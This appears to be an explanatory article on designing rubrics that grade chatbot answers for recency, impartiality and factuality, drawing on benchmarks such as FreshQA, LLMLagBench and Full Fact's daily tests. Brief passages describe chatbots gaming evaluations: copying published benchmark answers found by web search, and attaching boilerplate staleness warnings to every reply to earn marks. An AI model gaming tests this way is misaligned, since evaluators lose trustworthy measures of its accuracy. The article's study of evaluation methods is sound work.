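A fact that still holds has no $e$ yet. For the question "Who is the Pope?", the recent periods look like this:

| Answer | True from | True until |
|---|---|---|
| Francis | 13 March 2013 | 21 April 2025 |
| Nobody (the office was vacant) | 21 April 2025 | 8 May 2025 |
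| Leo XIV | 8 May 2025 | No end date yet |

Testers in the EBU study collected answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. ChatGPT told them that Francis was Pope, but he had died on 21 April, so the lag was between 33 and 50 days. Copilot's claim that NATO had 30 members had been false since Finland joined on 4 April 2023, a lag of more than two years.

Premature answers often come from announcements. "Bulgaria uses the euro" was premature in December 2025, because the country adopted it on 1 January 2026. "Pietro Parolin is the Pope" was never true, although many newspapers had named him as a favourite.

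A claim can be true in more than one period. Donald Trump was president from 2017 to 2021 and became president again in 2025, so any lag for "Trump is the president" runs from the end of the most recent period. A claim that includes its own date, such as "in March, traffic was down 12%", does not become outdated. A change may also take time to become public. If the council had counted cars in August but published the result on 10 September, a chatbot that gave the March figure on 5 September would have given the best one available. For measurements like this, the lag should run from publication.

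### Where outdated answers come from

A model learns from text collected up to some date, its training cutoff, and its memory contains nothing later. Most chatbots can also search the web, but they may not do so, especially if the question doesn't mention time, as in "How many members does NATO have?" If they do search, they may find only old pages, or find a current page and still give the old answer.

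| Cause | What the answer shows | What the grader needs to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The training data ended before the change, and the chatbot couldn't search | An old fact, usually with no links | The model's cutoff and search settings |
| The chatbot could search but didn't | The same | A log of its searches |
| The search returned old pages | Links to old pages | The pages' dates and the search results |
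| The chatbot had a current page but gave the old fact | A link to a page that contradicts the answer | The page, and a log of what the chatbot opened |

A grader with a dated reference answer can tell from the model's answer alone that it is stale, but not why. The first two causes look identical. Links provide clues to the other two, but not proof. For example, the page ChatGPT cited in its answer about the Pope had the right information, which suggests that ChatGPT misread it, but ChatGPT may never have opened the page.

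*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested a commercial model on facts that had an old value and a current one. The model often answered from snippets, the few lines of text shown with each search result, without opening a page. Most of its outdated answers and mismatched citations occurred in these cases. Supplying the page directly removed some of the errors. In the remaining errors, measurements inside the models tested showed that the new value gained strength, but not enough to displace the old one.

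Researchers who can see the searches and rerun the model can identify the cause more precisely. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) first check whether the search results contained the necessary evidence. If they didn't, they use a language model to judge whether the search queries were adequate. This separates bad queries, such as one with the wrong year, from good queries that failed to retrieve the evidence.

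The other test gives the model only the right evidence. If it still answers wrongly, it has misinterpreted that evidence. If it answers correctly, the researchers put the other pages back, and a wrong answer then means those pages distracted it. The method's diagnoses agreed closely with human ones, with an agreement score of 0.93 after correction for chance.

Hu and colleagues applied the tests to the wrong answers of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best models in their study. Distraction was the main cause. The models often had the right page but used a conflicting one, so a search engine that found more of the right pages would have prevented only some of the errors.

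### How far a model's memory reaches

Developers usually state a training cutoff, but a model's knowledge may become patchy well before that date. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured where models' knowledge ends with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. One question is who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Nobody could have known before that day that the answer would be Brian Thompson, the head of an insurance company.

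The models answered without searching. A model grader scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the reference answer. An algorithm then looked for dates when the average score suddenly dropped. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Drops detected | Questions declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
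| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

Claude's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, nearly two years before its stated cutoff, and then to 0.05. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop marks the end of one phase of training and that later phases added less. But Claude declined 47% of questions after the first drop, up from 29%, so some of the fall may reflect caution rather than missing knowledge.

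The last column matters more to users than the dates. After its drop, gpt-oss-120b still attempted about two-thirds of the questions, although its average score was only 0.19 out of 2. Claude had equally little knowledge of events after its last drop but nearly always declined to answer.

Asking a model for its own cutoff doesn't help much. Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, two years before its detected drop. A chatbot's warning that its knowledge ends in September 2021 may therefore be a factual error itself.

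LLMLagBench doesn't measure how often models give outdated answers. A question about who was shot on a particular day has no older answer, so a model without the information must decline or guess. A model can give an outdated answer to a question whose answer changes over time, such as "Who is the Pope?", and may do so with high confidence.

### Facts, sources and dates as separate criteria

A recency rubric can ask three things. Are the facts current? Are the sources recent enough to show that they are? Does the answer give the date of its information, or warn that it may be out of date? These four answers to the September question about the traffic scheme get different marks:

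| Answer | Facts | Sources | Date or warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Traffic is down 12%," with a link to the March count | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| "Traffic is down 12%," with a link to the August count | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| "In March, traffic was down 12%," with a link to the March count | Partial | Fail | Pass |
| "Traffic is down 4%," with a link to the August count | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The last answer is correct, but somebody who reads a saved copy in December won't know how old the figure is.

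To score sources, the grader has to date them. *Navigating the Shift* (2026), which compares the pages cited by three AI systems with Google's results, takes the date from a page's hidden metadata or its visible text, and labels the page undated if it finds neither. If $n$ pages have dates and page $i$ is $a_i$ days old, the freshness score is

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+a_i}.$$

The researchers then multiply $F$ by the share of pages that have a date, so a chatbot can't hide old sources by citing undated ones. For example, suppose a chatbot cites four pages: one from today, one 9 days old, one 99 days old and one with no date. $F$ is $(1 + 0.1 + 0.01)/3 = 0.37$, and the adjusted score is $0.37 \times 0.75$, or about 0.28.

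This formula suits breaking news better than other subjects. A page from today paired with one from ten years ago scores 0.5, while two pages from last week score only 0.125. The method also uses a page's publication date instead of its latest update when both dates are available, so a government page published in 2020 counts as six years old even if officials revised it yesterday. For a general rubric, it would be better to ask whether the source is recent enough to answer the question.

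The criterion on dates and warnings is easy to satisfy with boilerplate. A chatbot could end every reply with "this information may be out of date", including replies about fixed facts such as where Elon Musk was born. Evaluators could check for this by comparing how often warnings appear on questions whose answers change and on questions whose answers don't. If the rates are the same, the warnings don't help the user identify which answers may be outdated. A rubric could also give full marks for a specific date, such as "as of the August count", and half marks for a general warning about a fact that changes.

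Pęzik and colleagues give an example where such a statement was missing. They asked Llama 3.1 whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The answer relied on older American standards with higher thresholds. It omitted any mention of uncertainty and the fact that 15 had become the European Union's limit in February 2024. Whether the answer was stale depends on where the factory is, since a European rule doesn't replace an American one. If the answer had included the country and year of the standards it used, the user could have spotted the problem.

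### How much lag to tolerate

The age of a source is different from the lag of an answer, which is the time since the fact changed. A 2015 page that named Francis as Pope was ten years old on 20 April 2025 and still correct. Francis died the next day, so on 22 April the page was wrong, with a lag of one day. Old sources can therefore be acceptable for a fact that changes slowly, but users may still be unable to tolerate a long lag once it has changed.

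The acceptable lag depends on what the user might do with the answer. A population estimate that is a year behind rarely hurts anyone. A live football score is useless after a few minutes. If the rules on which documents voters must show have changed, even a day's lag could get somebody turned away from a polling station. A rubric can set a limit for each question or subject and accept answers whose lag is within it.

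These limits could be derived from data about how fast things change. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) examines how long a system can reuse saved search results. The researchers sorted thousands of questions into five classes, fetched web pages for them, and fetched the same pages again about 1 hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and 7 days later. From the share of pages that had changed, they estimated a half-life for each class, the time in which half the pages change.

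| Class of question | Half-life of the pages |
|---|---|
| Timeless | 22 days |
| Slow | 16 days |
| Medium | 15 hours |
| Fast | 3 hours |
| Real-time | 30 seconds |

If changes arrive at a steady rate, the probability that a page with half-life $h$ is unchanged after time $d$ is $2^{-d/h}$. To keep this at 95% or higher, $d$ can be at most about $0.074h$. This limit is 13 minutes for the fast class and 28 hours for the slow class.

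But for timeless questions the same rule gives 39 hours, which would mean checking a birthplace every other day. That interval is too short because the researchers measured changes to the text of web pages, not to the answers. An editor can rewrite a page about Musk without changing his birthplace. The 30-second figure is also an extrapolation, since the researchers first revisited pages after an hour. The half-lives are useful for ranking subjects by how quickly they change, but not for setting a time limit on any of them.

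### When the newest report is not the best one

A rubric that rewarded the latest source would sometimes reward the wrong answer. Later reports of a disaster are often more reliable than early ones, but a newer source can also be worse. If a blogger counts cars on one street for an hour in September and announces that traffic has risen by 9%, the council's August count is still better evidence, because it covers the whole town over a longer period.

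Hu and colleagues built a set of such traps around questions with changing answers. One concerns the record for the most wins of the Grammy award for Album of the Year. Until February 2024 two sound engineers, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, shared it with four wins each. A chatbot that looks up the record might find four kinds of misleading page:

- an old page that says the two are tied
- a 2026 page that says Taylor Swift has the most wins, which is true only among performing artists
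- a 2026 page from an unreliable site that republishes the old claim about the tie
- a 2026 page that invents a new record-holder

Choosing the newest page protects a model only against outdated pages. Hu and colleagues examined two earlier tests with conflicting pages and found that nearly all the misleading pages were older than the correct one, so a model could get full marks by always picking the latest. Their own test set also includes newer misleading pages, and they found that tests dominated by outdated pages make the task look substantially easier than it is.

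The grader's instructions should therefore require the best evidence available on the day of the question. A newer page should replace an older one only if it covers the same thing and is at least as trustworthy. In the traffic example, a good answer would give the council's figure and its date. It might mention the blogger's count, but it shouldn't give 9% as the current figure.

### From FreshQA to the tests of 2026

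Vu and colleagues introduced FreshQA in 2023. It was the first widely used test of whether chatbots give up-to-date answers. Its 600 questions fell into four classes: questions about facts that never change, about facts that change over several years, and about facts that change within a year, and questions with a false premise.

Graders could use relaxed grading, which required only a correct main answer, or strict grading, which required every claim in the reply to be true and up to date. "Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis after his death in 2024" would pass relaxed grading because it names the right Pope, but fail strict grading because Francis died in 2025. The difference between the two scores shows how many replies give the correct main answer but also contain a false or outdated claim.

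Tests of this kind become less useful as their facts enter the training data of later models. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% on the latest version of FreshQA without web access. Some of FreshQA's questions have permanent answers, but models also did well on its fast-changing ones. On LiveNewsBench's questions, which come from recent news, Gemini scored only 20.5% without web access. A good FreshQA score may therefore reflect recent training data rather than an ability to find out what has changed.

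In *GaRAGe*, Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) examined how models use old material they are given. Their 2,366 questions come with more than 35,000 passages, mostly from the web. Professional annotators classified 17.5% of the questions as fast-changing, 49.6% as slow-changing and 33% as static. They also marked how useful each passage was and labelled 7.8% of the passages as outdated. The time-sensitivity of the question determined whether an old passage could go into the reference answer.

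For 427 of the questions, the passages were not good enough to support an answer, and the right response was to say so. The best model recognized only 31% of these cases. Fast-changing questions had this problem more often because their passages were more likely to be outdated. Sorodoc and colleagues also found that performance fell noticeably on time-sensitive questions. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old, so we can't infer much about current chatbots from the 31%. But the test measures whether a chatbot can recognize that all its evidence is too old, which a score for correct answers leaves out.

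More recently, Hu and colleagues tested models on the FreshQA questions whose answers change rapidly and on two harder sets. One of these, SealQA, consists of questions that experts kept revising until leading models consistently failed them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Without search | With search | SealQA questions only, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 70.1 | 54.7 |
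| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0 | 64.6 | 56.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4 | 49.3 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16.7 | 40.3 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3 | 17.4 | 10.9 |

Search helped every model, but it added about 31 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and only 2 for Gemma 4. GPT-5.4 did much worse with other companies' search tools than with its own, so a recency score measures the model and its search tool together.

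The percentages are consistent with a set of only 144 questions, which makes the gap between the top two models eight answers. The experts chose the SealQA questions for their difficulty, so the scores are also weak evidence of how often models err on ordinary users' questions.

### Full Fact's ten weeks of daily questions

The tests above use each question once or a few times. For its benchmark, whose first report came out in October 2026, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Daily questioning catches faults that come and go. A chatbot that gives an outdated answer one day in seven would pass a one-day test six times out of seven.

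Full Fact's fact checkers and data scientists score the answers on five criteria:

- **Factuality:** whether the claims are verifiably accurate and represent the evidence correctly
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot expresses uncertainty, credits good sources and separates fact from opinion
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognizes when its knowledge may be stale
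- **Consistency:** whether it gives materially the same answer over time and when the question is worded differently
- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratically important questions are balanced, avoid amplifying misinformation and help people take part

The 22 questions that staff marked by hand for the first report ranged from simple factual ones to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. An appendix contains the questions, the benchmark answers and the full analysis. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news story from the same month, seems to describe this report and lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

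The chatbots gave reliable, accurate answers to many questions, and none repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Full Fact considers this most serious when the facts affect people's rights or entitlements. The chatbots also varied in how clearly they credited their sources, and one model once failed to give a coherent answer.

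Several models also gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. Under the rules in force in 2024, for example, voters in Scotland needed photo ID for UK general elections but not for elections to the Scottish Parliament. This kind of error resembles a stale answer, because in both cases the chatbot states a real rule where or when it doesn't apply. Reference answers on such subjects therefore need to specify a place as well as a date.

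A single mark for timeliness can't show whether a chatbot's facts were outdated or it didn't realize how old they were. Graders should also check for consistency only within a period when the correct answer stays the same. If a benefit rate changes on a Wednesday, a check across the whole week would reward a chatbot that keeps giving the old rate and penalize one that correctly switches to the new rate that day.

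Daily answers could also show how soon after a change each chatbot starts giving the new answer, which a one-day test can't measure. The evaluator would record the day of the change, the first day the chatbot gives the new answer, and the day from which it gives only the new answer. In the example, a chatbot might give the new rate on Friday, return to the old one on Saturday, and give only the new one from Monday. Its first correct answer would come two days after the change, but users couldn't rely on it until five days after.

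An earlier Full Fact trial tested chatbots on false claims circulating online and found 39 major errors in its first five months. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, but others kept giving wrong information.

Those citations reveal a difficulty for any public benchmark. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises to publish the results in full, which lets outsiders check the grading but could also let a chatbot with web search find the answers and copy them. Full Fact plans more reports over the following year. Adding some unpublished questions to each round would show whether the chatbots had improved generally or only on questions with published answers.

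### How reference answers age

Reference answers can also become outdated, and chatbots then score higher for giving the old answers than the current ones. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the correct answers to 10 of them have changed since the reference answers were written. A chatbot that answers every question correctly as of today scores 90, while one that gives all the original answers scores 100.

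Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers and the grading before blaming a model for an error. Changes in the world caused 86% of the annotation errors they found. In 76% of the annotation errors, the correct answer had changed, and in another 10%, the web page that was supposed to support the answer no longer did.

If 2% of the answers in a reference set change each month, about 11% will be out of date after six months and 22% after a year. An evaluator who updates the set once a year would therefore spend the last months before each update grading against answers of which about one in five is wrong.

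The simplest remedy is to store each reference answer with its dates. A useful record contains:

- the answer, and the place it applies to if rules differ
- the date it became true
- the date it stopped being true, or the date of the next check
- the source, with a saved copy in case the page changes
- the date of the last check

With these records, a grader can judge a saved answer against the facts on the day the chatbot wrote it. An answer from 30 April 2025 that names Francis as pope is stale by nine days, and one that names Leo XIV is premature. Once somebody has identified the claim, a simple program can classify the answer from the dates alone.

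Some reference answers have expiry dates that are known in advance. British income tax allowances apply to a tax year that ends on 5 April, so an answer about them can expire automatically on that day. Deaths and resignations are harder to predict, so questions about office-holders need a check shortly before each round of grading. Other questions can have a schedule based on how quickly the facts change, perhaps daily for a death toll and yearly for a population. If a reference answer is overdue for a check, the safest rule is to leave the question out of the scores until somebody has renewed the answer.

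Evaluators can also avoid the problem by choosing questions whose answers don't change. "Who was Pope on 1 June 2025?" will always have the same answer, but in a few years it will test historical knowledge instead of recency. Google's five-year rule for its FACTS search questions has the same drawback. Hu and colleagues' set of traps comes with a fixed collection of web pages, which keeps the test repeatable and still requires a model to choose between old and new information. However, it can't show whether a chatbot would find the new page on the live web.

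Renewing a test's questions means that scores from different editions are no longer directly comparable. If a chatbot scores 70% in January and 65% in June, it may have got worse, or the new questions may be harder. Running an older model with live search on both editions helps to show which, as long as its search tool hasn't changed between runs. If the older model's score also falls by about five points, the questions probably became harder.

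## Writing the criteria and combining the scores

Once a rubric has dated reference answers, its author has to decide what the grader should look at, what to ask about it and how to turn the verdicts into a score.

### What to grade

A grader can look at a single claim, a whole answer, an answer together with its prompt, or the pages that the answer cites. Single claims work well for checking facts, but a grader can spot omissions only by reading the whole answer. Judging impartiality usually requires the prompt, because a one-sided speech is a fault only if the user didn't ask for one. The cited pages need a separate grade, since an answer with even-handed wording can rely on a partisan source.

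NewsGuard looked for such sources before the 2026 American midterm elections. Its analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving 12 partisan websites that resemble local newspapers. Politico published the results in September as "'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms". According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site, but only one answer called a cited site partisan. The share of answers citing a partisan site ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT.

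The Alaska Navigator, backed by the Republican-aligned group One Nation, is one such publication. A chatbot could summarize its coverage of Alaska's Senate race in neutral language, and a grader who read only the answer would find nothing wrong.

NewsGuard picked prompts that involved these sites, so the 48.2% is not an estimate for ordinary election questions. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The left-leaning networks had published far more articles for the chatbots to find, which may explain the difference. NewsGuard also sells reliability ratings for news sources, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

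Sometimes a grader can't tell who is behind a page. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, describes sites of unknown origin that target key House races. ChatGPT's answers included material from them, while Google's products avoided promoting them. A grader can't answer "Is the publisher partisan?" with certainty for such a site, but can check "Does the page say who owns it?"

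Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a rubric for web pages in *SourceBench*, with eight criteria each scored from 1 to 5. Three concern the content (relevance, accuracy and objectivity), and five concern the page itself (freshness, ownership, author, the website's reputation and layout). They applied it to 3,996 pages from 12 chatbots and search tools. Freshness barely correlated with the other seven criteria, which is a good reason to score recency separately.

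A grade for the pages can't replace a grade for the answer, because good pages don't guarantee a good answer. GPT-5 had the best pages overall, scoring 89 out of 100, but on a set of debated questions it scored only 0.38 for acknowledging that the matter was in dispute. Gemini 3 Flash scored 79 for its pages and 0.72 for acknowledging the dispute.

### General criteria or criteria for each question

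A general criterion such as "Does the answer include the main viewpoints?" can go into a rubric for any contested question, but the grader has to work out what the viewpoints are. A specific criterion such as "Does the answer report that residents say the air is cleaner?" is much easier to check, but somebody has to write it, and it works for only one question.

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work the second approach takes. The test has 101 requests for long research reports and 2,593 criteria, about 26 per request. One person drafted the criteria for each request, a second worked through them with the first, and a third reviewed the result. The whole project took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 per request.

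*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) found that model graders were best at telling good answers from bad ones when they used criteria written for the particular question. It tested them on medical questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test with criteria written by doctors. The graders used no criteria, five general ones, 37 that many questions shared, or the question-specific ones. With the general and shared criteria, good and bad answers often passed the same checks and tied.

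The test probably overstates the advantage of question-specific criteria, though, because Dhole made the bad answers by having a model follow criteria for unrelated questions. Such answers can be clear and accurate but fail to address the question, and question-specific criteria are best at catching that fault.

Having a language model write the criteria would save most of the work. When Dhole tried this, 56% of the human-written criteria had no close match in the model's version. Showing the model the criteria for similar questions cut that to 41%, but also produced more overlapping criteria. For example, one rewarded advice to transfer a woman in labour to a better-equipped hospital, and another deducted points for not giving that advice, so leaving it out counted against an answer twice.

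One of Dhole's examples has a worse problem. The model wrote ten criteria for the question about labour, and five of them gave negative points for good behaviour, such as "Does not downplay the urgency of complications". The grader adds up the points for every criterion an answer meets, so a perfect answer would earn 17 points, lose 17 and score zero. Anyone using machine-written criteria should first test them on an answer they know to be good.

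A sensible compromise is to keep the criteria for all three dimensions general and attach a short list of specifics to each question. For the traffic scheme, the criterion might be "Does the answer report every viewpoint on the list?" and the list might be "traders' lost sales; residents' cleaner air". Scores for different questions then measure the same thing, and graders don't have to guess what to look for.

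### Yes or no, or something in between

A yes-or-no criterion is easy to apply but treats a near miss as a complete failure. If a newer figure exists, "In March, traffic was down 12%" is less misleading than "Traffic is down 12%", but both fail the question "Does the answer give the latest figure?" A middle level would separate them, but graders would then have to agree on what counts as "partly".

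To measure the trade-off, Sharma and colleagues had three research systems write the reports, then graded each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. For a yes-or-no version, they counted "partly satisfied" as not satisfied.

| System | Three levels | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

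Partial credit raised every score by six to eight points but did not change the systems' ranking. Agreement between human and model graders, measured as the average of the F1 scores for each verdict, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels but only 0.53 to 0.57 with three. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating the systems any better.

Part of that drop comes from the number of levels. If all verdicts were equally common, a grader who guessed at random would score about 0.5 with two levels and 0.33 with three, a gap nearly as large as the one they found. Their result is still a reason to prefer yes-or-no criteria when only the ranking matters, but it doesn't show that graders can't use a middle level.

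In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six language models scored 150 items three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students' and models' average scores agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. Because graders could use fractions on all three scales, the study compares ranges of numbers and doesn't show whether five levels are better than two.

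Li and colleagues also had the models score larger sets of items on each scale. For subjective tasks, such as judging the quality of a summary, a model's scores on different scales often didn't match even after conversion to a common range. So an evaluator who changes the scale between two rounds of a test can't make the scores comparable just by rescaling the old ones.

Splitting a criterion into two yes-or-no questions can often give the benefit of a middle level. For example, a rubric could use "Does the answer give the latest figure?" and "Does it say what date the figure is from?" If the latest figure is a 4% drop in traffic, "Traffic is down 12%" passes neither question. "In March, traffic was down 12%" passes only the second, and "Traffic is down 4%" passes only the first. The first question should carry more weight so that the answer with the latest figure scores higher than the one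 with an outdated figure.

### Describing the answer before scoring it

A rubric can ask the grader only to record what is in the answer, and leave the scoring to fixed rules. *Polistemics* does this with its five yes-or-no questions about party positions. For answer A of the traffic example, a grader might record that the answer gives an undated 12% fall, that the figure comes from the March count, that an August count was available, and that the answer reports both the traders' and the residents' views. A short program then applies a rule, such as "an undated figure that a newer one has replaced scores 0 for recency".

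This makes the rules easy to change. An evaluator who decides that outdated claims should also fail factuality can change one line and recalculate every score without regrading anything. It also helps settle disputes. If two graders record different dates for a figure, they can look up the correct one, but if they give an answer 2 and 3 for "freshness", they may have nothing to check.

In *SourceBench*, a model grader scoring a page's freshness is instructed to look first for the date of the last update, then for the publication date, and then for clues in the text. An update within the past year earns a 5. A program could apply that rule once it had the dates, but the model both finds the dates and assigns the score. Its freshness scores differed from the human graders' by 0.91 points on average, compared with 0.37 to 0.56 for the other criteria.

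The scale may have contributed, because it mixes a page's age with whether the page is still correct. A page one to two years old that is still valid gets a 4, and a clearly obsolete one gets a 2, but a page dated three years ago that is still correct has no obvious score. Recording age and correctness separately would avoid this.

A form like this can miss faults that its author didn't think of. Answer H dismissed the scheme's critics as spreaders of misinformation, and a form that recorded only figures, dates and viewpoints would leave that out. Adding a space for any other serious fault, and having a person read what graders write there, would help catch such problems.

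### Turning a vague criterion into four checks

"The answer is balanced" leaves nearly everything to the grader. One person may count viewpoints while another listens for tone. These four questions cover most of what people mean by it:

| Question for the grader | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer report every viewpoint on the list? | "Traders report lost sales, and residents report cleaner air." | "Traders report lost sales." |
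| Does it say who holds each opinion? | "Some traders want the council to scrap the scheme." | "The council should scrap the scheme." |
| Does it describe each side's statements in equivalent terms? | "Traders say sales are down. Residents say the air is cleaner." | "Traders claim sales are down. Residents point out that the air is cleaner." |
| If it repeats a factual claim that has no support, does it say so? | "A campaigner says traffic has risen, but no count supports this." | "The council says traffic has fallen, while campaigners say it has risen." |

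Without the last question, the first would reward false balance, and a chatbot could improve its score by presenting every rumour as another viewpoint.

The first three questions below test "the answer is up to date" using the recency criteria from the previous section, and the fourth covers anything else in the answer that can change. For the fourth, suppose that the scheme ran every day until July, when the council ended it at weekends.

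| Question for the grader | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Is the main figure the latest one available? | "Traffic is down 4%." | "Traffic is down 12%." |
| Does the answer give the figure's date? | "In August, traffic was down 4%." | "Traffic is down 4%." |
| Does a cited page support the current figure? | A link to the August count | A link to the March count |
| Are the other changeable facts still true? | "The scheme runs on weekdays." | "The scheme runs every day." |

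A sentence can pass one question and fail another, as "Traffic is down 4%" does here. That is fine as long as the questions cover different things. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues say that the criteria in a good rubric should, among other things, be independent of each other and worded so that different graders can check each one and get the same result.

Brief examples also help graders. When Sharma and colleagues added them to their criteria, agreement on yes-or-no verdicts between people and the best model grader rose by one to three percentage points, but it fell by about 20 points when a language model rewrote the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples. They suspect the longer versions had drifted from the original meaning.

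Disagreement can also show which questions need rewriting. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) compared human and model verdicts on each item of a checklist for research papers. The researchers began with papers about post-traumatic stress disorder, revised the checklist, and then tested the new version on other subjects as well. Testing on new material matters because a revised question may work only on the papers that prompted the revision. A rewrite can also raise agreement without improving the question. Replacing "Does the answer report every viewpoint?" with "Does the answer contain the word 'residents'?" would produce near-perfect agreement, but the new question wouldn't check whether any viewpoints were missing.

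### Combining the three scores

The table compares four ways of combining the scores of six answers. A, B and C each have one serious fault, and each averages 1.33 out of 2. D has no faults. J and K are new answers. J says "In March, traffic was down 12%" and reports both views, while K has a minor fault on every dimension. The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. The last column is the ordinary mean, but an answer needs at least 1 for factuality to get any score.

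| Answer | Factuality, impartiality, recency | Mean | Minimum | Geometric mean | Mean, if factuality passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| B | 2, 0, 2 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| C | 0, 2, 2 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | Fail |
| D | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| J | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.59 | 1.67 |
| K | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean lets a strength make up for a serious fault, so it ranks A, B and C above K. Whether that ranking is right depends on the question. A reader might well prefer K's three small faults to C's wrong figure.

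The minimum doesn't allow this, but it gives J and K the same score even though J is better on two dimensions. The geometric mean separates J from K and still gives zero to any answer with a zero, but its ranking can depend on how the levels are numbered. If the evaluator numbers the same three levels 1 to 3 instead of 0 to 2, A's scores become 3, 3 and 1 (geometric mean 2.08) and K's become 2, 2 and 2 (geometric mean 2), so A now ranks above K. The ordinary mean and the minimum keep the same order under either numbering.

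A required pass on factuality suits questions where a false answer is useless even if it is balanced. But A still passes, because under the convention used here an outdated figure loses marks only for recency. If the question asked which documents a voter needs to bring, an outdated rule would do as much harm as an invented one. Rubrics for questions whose answers change should therefore require a pass on recency too.

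A heavy weight isn't the same as a required pass. Sharma and colleagues give each criterion a weight $w_i$ from −5 to 5 and call it mandatory if the weight is 4 or 5 in either direction. If $m_i$ is 1 for a criterion the answer satisfies, 0.5 for one it partly satisfies and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}.$$

Suppose a rubric for the traffic question has three mandatory criteria worth 4 points each: the latest figure, the traders' view and the residents' view. It also has three optional extras worth 3, 3 and 2 points. An answer that meets all the mandatory criteria and none of the extras scores 12/20, or 60%. An answer that includes the traders' view and every extra, but gives the March figure and leaves out the residents' view, also scores 60%. Sharma and colleagues warn that a 60% total can mean either dangerous gaps or a lack of polish, and their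 formula doesn't show which.

Reporting the three scores separately avoids most of these problems and should be the default. But averages over many answers can still hide how many of them are seriously faulty. Suppose one chatbot's replies to three users are A, B and C, while another gives two flawless answers and one that fails on everything. Both average 1.33 for factuality, impartiality and recency, yet every user of the first chatbot got a seriously faulty answer, compared with one in three for the second. Publishing the share of answers without a serious fault alongside the three averages would show this difference.

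That share also has a drawback, because adding criteria can lower it but never raise it. For example, the 90% failure rate for election answers in Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* counts any answer with at least one of three kinds of flaw. If Forum AI added a fourth kind, the rate could rise even if the chatbots hadn't changed. Failure rates like this are comparable only when they count the same kinds of flaw.

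### When a criterion doesn't apply

Suppose a test has ten questions, four of them contested, and a chatbot gives slanted answers to two of those four. If the evaluator leaves out the other six, the chatbot's impartiality score is 2/4, or 50%. If the six count as passes, the score is 8/10, or 80%. Adding more uncontested questions, such as ones about birthplaces and capital cities, would raise the second score further.

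The 50% is the better measure of how the chatbot handles contested questions, but it rests on only four answers, so the evaluator should publish the counts with it. The evaluator should also fix the type of each question in advance, because otherwise a grader could avoid judging an awkward case by calling the criterion inapplicable. "Not applicable" also needs to be a separate verdict from "cannot assess", which is for cases where the criterion does apply.

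Refusals raise the same problem, and they can change the headline figure. NewsGuard regularly tests ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the share of responses repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35% in the year to August 2025. Over the same period, the share of prompts that the chatbots didn't answer fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, so the rise in false responses may overstate how much worse the chatbots became.

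| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated a false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 0% |
| Answered without repeating it | 51% | 65% |
| False claims as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

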